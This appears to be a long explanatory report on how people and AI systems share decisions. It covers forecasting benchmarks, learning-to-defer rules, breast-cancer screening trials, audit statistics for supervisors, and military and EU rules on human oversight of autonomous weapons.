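The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, which means they typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22 percent higher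 than the bots did. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a lead of 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems matched them. But the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

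Combining people and bots is promising when they are equally accurate (σm = σh). The formula then gives each side a weight of one half, and error variance falls by (1 − ρ)/2, which is a 10 percent improvement even at a correlation of 0.8. But the correlation may be much closer to 1 when people and bots read the same news, which would make the improvement smaller.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, directly tested whether people could improve on language models' predictions. While fundraising was still under way, models and people predicted how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best person. Teams of people and models did no better than the best model alone. But the 346 managers in the study had exactly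 the same information as the models, so they had little chance to contribute anything the models lacked.

Beating a market price is an even harder test. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions drawn from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters had done worse than that price. No forecaster, including the superforecasters' median and the best AI system, reliably beat it. Combining either of these with the price might still improve on the price alone, as it did with the weaker language models in Tiwari and colleagues' study. But a forecaster who outranks others on these questions hasn't necessarily added anything to the price.

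Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for combining superforecasters with AI. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which could still be right. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI's ability is less clear on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

For ordinary questions about public events, these results give little reason to expect that adding a person who has read the same news as the machine will improve the forecast much. Someone with an unpublished report from a local contact is more likely to help. Averaging answers would be an easy way to test both kinds of adviser, provided the forecasters record them separately.

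### Advice about goals

The discussion so far assumes that advice can be scored against a true answer. Some advice is about what the machine's goal should be, and an adviser's track record can't determine that.

Suppose two casualties need the only operating table. Surgery would raise the first patient's chance of survival from 20 to 60 percent and the second's from 70 to 95 percent. If they survive, the first would live another 10 years and the second another 55. A rule that maximises the expected number of survivors would choose the first patient, because a gain of 40 percentage points is larger than a gain of 25. Given the same medical predictions, a rule that maximises expected years of life would choose the second, because surgery would add about 14 expected years for the second patient (0.25 × 55) and only 4 for the first (0.40 × 10).

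The weighting formula doesn't help here, because σh measures errors and neither surgeon is making an error by preferring one rule to the other. The relevant questions are who has the authority to choose the goal and whether they chose it before the casualties arrived.

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced a programme on this problem called In the Moment. It uses medical triage, both in small units and after mass-casualty events, because experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first without any of them being wrong. Its researchers identify the attributes that shape the choices of trusted medical decision-makers, such as how they weigh one consideration against another. The researchers then build algorithms to match those attributes and test whether people would be willing to delegate decisions to the algorithms.

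Here the person's advice is a pattern of choices that the algorithm should follow in new cases, which is useful when there is no time to ask anyone. But matching a trusted medic's choices shows only that the algorithm follows that medic's priorities, and another medic's might differ. People may also be willing to delegate to an algorithm because its choices match their own, even where they are mistaken about the medicine.

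Advice often mixes facts and goals. A medic who says "take her first" may have noticed bleeding that the sensors missed, or may think that children should come before adults. The system needs to ask the medic which it is. It can weight an observation about bleeding by how reliable such observations have been, but it should apply a priority for children only if someone with the authority to set priorities has approved it. The bail research had the same problem, because an override could reflect either skill or leniency.

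### Whether advisers keep making an effort

A common objection is that people will stop giving good advice once they no longer make the decision, because they have little reason to study the tanker carefully if the software may not use their answer.

The worry is reasonable, but people who keep the final decision don't always make an effort either. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with poorer AI or none. They were using the AI as decision support, which is supposed to keep people engaged.

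Forecasting tournaments are evidence on the other side. The Metaculus professionals make no decisions, yet the bots took two years to approach their standard. However, these forecasters are unusually skilled and motivated, and they know that someone will score every answer. A tired officer filling in a form at 3 a.m. may lack that motivation and may not expect anyone to score the answers.

Some people will also resent the loss of control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Letting people make limited adjustments might therefore make the arrangement more acceptable, although accepting an algorithm is different from giving it careful advice.

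Advisers who care too much about the result can also exaggerate their estimates. An adviser who knows their estimate gets a weight of one seventh can move the answer by 5 tonnes by reporting a figure 35 tonnes away from the machine's. If the rule then learns to trust them less, they have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. The best protection is to judge advisers on whether their reports were accurate, never on how far they moved the decision, but to give them feedback on both. The battle manager should hear that the tanker did lose 5 tonnes and that the software changed the plan because of it.

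## Choosing which cases go to a person

Advisers have to notice for themselves that they know something useful. With referral, the machine sends a person the cases it may have got wrong. A battle manager can't read 6,000 solutions in an hour, but might be able to read the 60 that the software rates as least certain.

In referral, the machine answers every case and scores its confidence in each answer. A rule uses those scores to select cases for a person to decide, and the machine's answers to the rest go through unreviewed. Researchers usually call this process deferral.

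### The referral rule

The machine should refer a case when its own expected error is greater than the person's expected error plus the cost of asking:

> refer if em > eh + c

Here em is the probability that the machine is wrong about the case, eh is the probability that the person would be wrong about it, and c is the burden of asking the person, measured in errors. If asking 20 times is as bad as making one error, c is 0.05. Suppose the person would be right 80 percent of the time, so eh is 0.20. A machine with a 70 percent chance of being right should refer the case, because its em of 0.30 is more than eh + c, which is 0.25. A machine with a 78 percent chance of being right should keep the case, even though the person is slightly more accurate, because its em of 0.22 is less than 0.25.

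If the person has time for only a fixed number of cases, the rule should refer those where em exceeds eh by the most.

Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a person can decide 100 of the 1,000. The number of errors that remain depends on which 100 cases the person gets and how many of those they decide correctly.

| Cases the person decides | Machine errors among them | Person's accuracy on them | Person's errors | Errors in the other 900 | Total errors |
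|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 least certain | 30 | 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 least certain | 30 | 65% | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| 100 at random | 5 | 80% | 20 | 45 | 65 |

The machine is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 70 percent of the time on its 100 least certain cases. A person only has to beat 70 percent on those cases to reduce total errors, so someone much less accurate than the machine can still help. On randomly chosen cases, the person would have to beat 95 percent. In the first row, 100 referrals prevent 10 errors, so they are worth making if one error is worse than ten referrals.

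### From rejecting cases to learning to defer

In the simplest version of the rule, the machine declines to answer whenever its expected error on a case is above a fixed threshold, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and these rejections.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that this is a special case of a more general rule, which they called learning to defer. A fixed threshold is right only if the person is equally good at every case, because eh is then a constant that can be included in the cost of asking. Otherwise the machine also has to learn which cases the person is good at. Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on melanomas without pigment. A fixed threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program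 should answer even though it is uncertain. Similarly, it should refer fewer cases from a group of patients the doctor is biased against.

Training a machine to do this proved difficult. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the earlier training method could produce a machine that never deferred. During training, the machine's errors on its training examples fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the machine appeared better than the expert everywhere. They proposed a different method and tested it on pictures from 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94 percent of the time in some categories and guessed in the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the categories, the new method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than referring cases by the machine's confidence alone,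 a modest gain given that the expert's strengths were unusually clear-cut. Outside that range, the two methods were about equally accurate.

### Breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening is the best-tested use of referral. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

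Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each AI-supported examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI-supported group detected 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

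*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

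ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12 percent reduction. That is too strong, because the trial's results are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. They do rule out a rise of 20 percent or more, which was the limit the researchers had set in advance. The extra detections (1.4 per 1,000) also far outnumber the interval cancers apparently avoided (0.2 per 1,000), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them sooner may still have helped the women.

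MASAI is strong evidence that software can select which mammograms need a second reader. It doesn't show that software can clear women by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the effect of the referral rule from the effect of the software's marks on the images.

A Spanish trial went further and let the software clear low-risk examinations with no human reading. It compared this approach with double reading without AI in 31,000 women (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2026). But the number of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8 percent, which exceeded the trial's limit. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, reports that about the same share of recalled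 women had cancer under both approaches, so the extra recalls included cancers as well as false alarms.

In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### A rule learned from past cases

MASAI's cut-off depended only on the software's score. CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, also uses the clinicians' past performance. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic software's confidence score, the clinicians' verdict and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. It then estimates, for each possible score, whether the clinicians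 or the software did better on cases with similar scores. A new case goes to the clinicians if its score falls in the range where they did better.

The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England. When it referred cases to the usual double reading, the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, with no loss in cancers detected. False positives fell by 25 percent according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results suggest a figure closer to 20. CoDoC also referred more women over 70, for whom the software was less reliable than the radiologist, even though it was not given their ages.

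Its tuberculosis results show that referral doesn't always help. Five commercial programs read chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and all did better than the radiologists. Referring some cases to a radiologist still reduced false positives for three programs, but it didn't help the two best. Even a rule given the unfair advantage of training on the test cases barely improved on those two, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much.

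CoDoC's results come from simulations on old records, and these simulations assume that clinicians would judge a referred case exactly as they did when no machine was involved.

### Errors the machine is sure about

In the worked example, 20 of the machine's 50 errors are among the 900 cases it doesn't refer. Even a perfect reviewer of the other 100 would miss those 20. A leaking tanker is likely to cause such an error. If the software has no record of the leak, the leak can't lower its confidence, and the plan goes ahead without review. Referral therefore can't replace advisers who report information the machine lacks.

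Screening data give an idea of how many cancers a score-based rule might fail to send to a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* measured how often cancers got the top score of 10, which in MASAI meant that a second radiologist read the mammogram. The version used in MASAI gave that score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers and 44.5 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader, though some interval cancers can't be seen at screening by anyone.

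The risk is greater when no person reads the low-scoring cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which referring only the high-risk ones would have cut human reading by about 70 percent but missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that the radiologists had found. Other screening studies automatically cleared 20 to 70 percent of examinations, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, so the share that no person reads is partly a choice.

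A language model that writes a whole plan doesn't automatically give a useful score for whether the plan is right. Designers can create one, for example by asking the model the same question ten times, and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. But if the model has the wrong fuel figure, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

### Harder cases and how people read a referral

Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied software that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The software was right on 97.8 percent of the images it decided itself and 57.7 percent of those it referred to a person. The researchers then showed 198 people a set of referred images, half of which the software had got wrong. Without seeing the software's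 answer, they were right on 66.3 percent of the images it had got right but only 50.5 percent of those it had got wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve.

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how much referral will help. In the worked example, if a reviewer who scores 80 percent on ordinary cases scores 65 percent on referred ones, referral adds 5 errors instead of preventing 10.

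Reviewers who do the job for long enough will also learn that the machine is more likely to be wrong on the cases it refers. In the worked example, it is wrong on 30 percent of those cases and about 2 percent of the rest. Knowing that a case was referred can make reviewers more accurate. In the Serengeti study, people were right 61.9 percent of the time when told that the software had deferred, compared with 58.4 percent when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people realised the images were hard and concentrated more. Showing them the software's answer made them less accurate on average.

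In medicine, the same kind of message had a worse effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians read written descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and were asked to decide how to treat them. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some patients, the software gave a prediction for some of these conditions and displayed the message "the model defers to you" for the others.

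| On the conditions the software would mostly have got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **AI's answer shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **AI defers** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the software's wrong answers prevented a rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw those answers. When the software gave no answer about a condition, they may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that a missing answer didn't mean this. They also rated the cases as slightly harder. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among those who had used them before. Experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

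These studies suggest that designers should test the wording of a referral as carefully as the rule that decides which cases to refer. They can also choose what information to send with a case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer so that the system chooses both which expert gets a case and what information that expert receives, with a fee for each choice. An air-planning system built this way might send a doubtful route to an intelligence officer and pay for a new satellite image to help the officer assess it.

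### Adding cases at random

A random sample of the cases the machine keeps should also go to a reviewer. Reviewers have no other way to see errors the machine is sure about, and the sample lets a supervisor track how common those errors are. A small sample can miss them. If 20 of the 900 kept cases are wrong, a random 100 will contain about two errors on average, and about one such sample in eleven will contain none.

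The random cases also help keep the referral rule up to date. If people see only the cases the machine refers, nobody can tell whether they have become better than the machine at the kinds of case it handles alone. CoDoC's designers could compare radiologists with software at every confidence score because radiologists had read all the mammograms. Mixing unlabelled random cases in with the referred ones also makes it harder for reviewers to treat every case as suspect.

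The reviewer's answer shouldn't automatically replace the machine's in these cases, because the machine will usually be right when the two disagree. A second reviewer, or later evidence such as a biopsy result, should settle the disagreements.

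## People as supervisors who set limits and stop the system

Supervisors do most of their work before the software sends out its first plan. A battle manager, for example, sets a goal, such as keeping two fighters over a strait all night, and limits, such as a minimum fuel reserve. The software then gets permission to act within a set period and area, perhaps until 6 a.m. and only south of a river. Overnight, the battle manager watches totals, such as how many aircraft landed below their fuel reserve, and can tighten a limit, shrink the area or stop the software if the totals look wrong. In the morning, someone has to account for what happened, which requires a record of the settings and everything the software did.

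Permission should expire because the facts behind it can change. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying civilians. A weapon given permission to hit the bus in the morning might kill civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

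Supervising takes much less time than approving each decision. If reading a plan takes two minutes, approving 1,000 plans takes about 33 hours, while auditing a sample of 100 takes a little over three. But a supervisor often discovers a bad plan only after it has done harm that a checker could have prevented. Supervision alone is therefore a poor choice where a single error would be a disaster, unless a fixed limit makes that error impossible.

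### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. A simple formula estimates it:

> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without a person's attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time it needs help. If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones.

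This estimate is optimistic because a drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one or fails to notice that it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds this waiting time to the interaction time. With an average wait of 3 minutes, the same operator can handle only 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3 drones. In the paper's simulations, including waits reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator handled only exceptions, the reduction was 36 percent.

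Experiments also show a limit to how many systems one person can supervise. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16. The researchers suggest that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

Yet in a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots and was overloaded only for short periods. The commander could give an order to a whole group and let software divide the work. One commander is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the number of separate problems matters more than the number of vehicles.

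Those problems may also occur together. If jamming disrupts all six drones at once and each needs two minutes of attention, the last one waits ten minutes. A supervisor who easily handles six drones on an average night may therefore have too many when supervision is most needed.

### Finding a fault that no single decision reveals

Suppose the software underestimates fuel burn by a tonne per flight for one type of aircraft. Individual flights typically differ from the forecast by about three tonnes anyway, so a checker looking at one flight would see nothing unusual. But the average of 100 flights typically differs by only about 0.3 tonnes (3/√100). An average underestimate of a tonne would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, unless something like a week of headwinds had affected every flight.

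A supervisor can track outright errors in a similar way. Suppose the software normally gets 1 percent of plans wrong, and each week someone carefully examines a random 100. The audit will find one error on average. If the true error rate is still 1 percent, it will find four or more only about 2 percent of the time:

> P(4 or more) = 1 − [0.99¹⁰⁰ + 100(0.01)(0.99⁹⁹) + 4,950(0.01²)(0.99⁹⁸) + 161,700(0.01³)(0.99⁹⁷)] ≈ 0.018

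The terms in brackets are the chances of finding zero, one, two and three errors. Finding four errors is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding three or fewer is much weaker evidence that the software is fine, as the next table shows.

| Cases audited | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of alarm if the rate is still 1% | If it has risen to 3% | If it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
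| 100 | 4 or more | 1.8% | 35% | 74% |
| 200 | 6 or more | 1.6% | 56% | 94% |
| 500 | 11 or more | 1.3% | 89% | Over 99% |

An audit of 100 cases would miss a tripling of the error rate about two-thirds of the time. Weekly audits of this size would also produce about one false alarm a year even when nothing has changed.

Rare errors take far larger samples to measure than common ones. If an audit of 100 cases finds no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

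Audits also take time, and only limits set in advance can prevent the errors that occur before the results arrive. Suppose the software makes 1,000 plans a day, someone audits 100 of them, and the results arrive two days later. If a fault raises the error rate to 5 percent on Monday morning, the supervisor can't learn of it until Wednesday evening. By then the software has sent out 3,000 plans, with about 150 errors instead of the usual 30.

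Often the biggest difficulty is that no one knows the right answer. People can measure how much fuel an aircraft has left when it lands, but after an airstrike they may have no safe way to find out who was in the building. They also usually don't learn about real targets that the software failed to suggest. A second reviewer can help, but agreement between the reviewer and the software is weak evidence if both rely on the same old map.

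Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor notices 80 percent of real errors and wrongly marks 2 percent of good plans as errors. A true error rate of 1 percent will then look like 2.8 percent, and an audit of 100 plans will set off the alarm about 30 percent of the time even when nothing is wrong. The supervisor should therefore set the alarm using past audits by similar reviewers rather than the software's true error rate.

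When an alarm turns out to be real, stopping everything may not be the best response. In DASH 3, 48 percent of people's plans were valid, compared with 97 percent of the software's. If a fault reduced the software's figure to 90 percent, handing all the planning back to people under the same conditions would make the plans much worse. It would probably be better to stop the software from planning for the affected aircraft and leave the rest running. The supervisor needs to know in advance what will replace the software and how good it is.

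### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, already requires some of the supervisor's controls for autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It therefore excludes software that ranks targets for a person to approve, even though the ranking shapes the decision before it reaches that person. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each attack, records that people can read, and a legal review of the software.

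They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage, which is harder to achieve. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, assuming no sleep and only one stage of review. The rule would require many more reviewers or far fewer targets.

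The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, but according to Yu, the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, applies to military AI in general. It asks states to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to train people to understand a system's limits. According to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), sixty countries have endorsed it. But it isn't legally binding, and no one checks whether states follow it.

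#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Their definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only recommends targets to a person doesn't meet this definition by itself. But the wording is loose, so sensors and analysis software that can feed information to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it. States might then have to review the legality of such sensors and software as they do for new weapons.

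The group's chair says that the elements require control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. It is less clear whether supervision would be enough. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked at an earlier meeting whether people can exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects a target. Turkey answered, in another United Nations transcript, that the text doesn't require constant direct control at every phase. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

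The agreed text is weaker than the July draft. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed several provisions in the final 15 hours of talks. One would have required a person to review AI-selected targets before an attack, and another would have required weapons to work in a "predictable and reliable" way. The loss of the second may matter more to a supervisor, because limits on time and area are little use if no one can predict what the weapon will do within them. The chair said the elements still require that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

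In November 2026, states had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. A coalition of campaign groups counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference works by consensus, and the US and Russia objected. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "negotiate" had become "elaborate" by 3:30 a.m. on the last day. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks states that want one should now pursue it elsewhere.

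#### European law and nuclear weapons

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed duties of human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring tools and some tools that police use to assess evidence. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay it until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

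Article 14 of the Act may require a hospital's triage software to have a stop function. The requirement doesn't apply to an army's targeting software, because the Act exempts AI that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz still cited the US-China agreement in spring 2026 as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. But the agreement is only a statement, with no inspections, and one of the two leaders has since left office. It also covers only the decision to launch, and much of the danger may lie in the warning software that informs that decision.

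### Oversight that people can't perform

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what these policies require, because experiments show that people are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and at deciding when to override it. Such policies make governments more comfortable using faulty algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the policies can also shift the blame from the agency and the software company to the person assigned to oversee the algorithm.

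Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. The agency would then have to produce evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes, and submit both for public approval. A requirement to "remain aware of automation bias" would do little to satisfy this test unless experiments showed that awareness helped people catch errors.

The bail research supports much of Green's argument, although a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm. However, the judges were deciding individual cases, and a supervisor who audits samples doesn't have to judge each case better than the software does. Audits can fail too, but an agency can calculate how likely an audit is to find a fault of a given size.

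In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel's light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

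A battle manager could end up in the same position if audit results always arrive two days late, because they couldn't have discovered Monday's fault on Monday. Most of the responsibility for that day's errors belongs to whoever chose to run the software with such slow audits. Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor depends on what information they had and whether they had the time and authority to act on it. A good log can show this, so it protects the supervisor as well as exposing their mistakes.

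### The argument from responsibility

Many people think a person should make some decisions even if that doesn't make the result more accurate. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) applies this view to killing and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

One version of the argument concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. If a machine chooses its own targets, Sparrow thought, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice they couldn't control or predict, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. The legal version is that the laws of war place duties on states and people, and machines can't have duties. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability requires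 meaningful human control over weapons.

The argument for requiring a human decision is easy to accept when doing so causes no extra harm. Suppose, though, that a machine would wrongly hit civilians in 20 of 1,000 strikes, and a person choosing targets in the same situations would do so in 25. Requiring the person to decide would mean five more wrong strikes. A defender could say that a person can understand what killing someone means, refuse an order and answer for the decision afterwards. But the civilians hit in those five strikes would be harmed for the sake of these benefits, and they might well prefer the machine. The argument seems much stronger if human decisions lead to five more wrong strikes than if they lead to fifty, so even its supporters have a reason to measure the difference.

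Another reply is that a supervisor can be responsible too. A commander who knows a weapon's error rate and permits its use in one area for one night is responsible for that decision, much as a commander is responsible for an artillery barrage without aiming every shell. This argument is strongest when the permission is narrow, because the law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. A commander can do that for three known radar sites, but hardly for every target a weapon might find in a province over the next month.

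Keeping a person in charge of each strike doesn't guarantee accountability. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that war crimes require wilful conduct, and that a state is responsible only for acts that break international law. An honest mistake can therefore kill many civilians with no one legally responsible, as may happen with the strike on an Iranian school in March 2026. Crootof proposes ways to compensate civilians harmed by such accidents. These could help victims' families whether a person or a machine chose the target, and would give states a financial reason to prevent further mistakes.

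## Complacency in people who watch reliable machines

A supervisor or checker who spots 80 percent of errors in a short test may spot far fewer on the fifth night of watching software that rarely fails. One possible reason is complacency, which means watching the software too little. But people also miss faults because they have been watching for too long or because faults are rare, and it takes careful experiments to tell these causes apart.

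### Time on watch

During the Second World War, Allied aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a US National Academies report, these operators were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The aim, according to Shalev in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, was to find the best length for a shift.

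Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank dial like the hand of a clock, one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps instead of one, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 percent in the second. The miss rate barely rose after that, reaching 28 percent in the last half hour of a two-hour session.

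Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that training and willpower can't prevent lapses, even in elite soldiers or experienced meditators. Lapses may well be unavoidable, but Mackworth's participants, though they got worse, still caught more than 70 percent of the jumps at the end.

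### Attention that goes elsewhere

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch. A battle manager also has to answer the radio and brief crews, and can easily neglect the software's fuel totals if they have looked fine all week.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine caught about 88 percent of malfunctions throughout for some participants and about 56 percent throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

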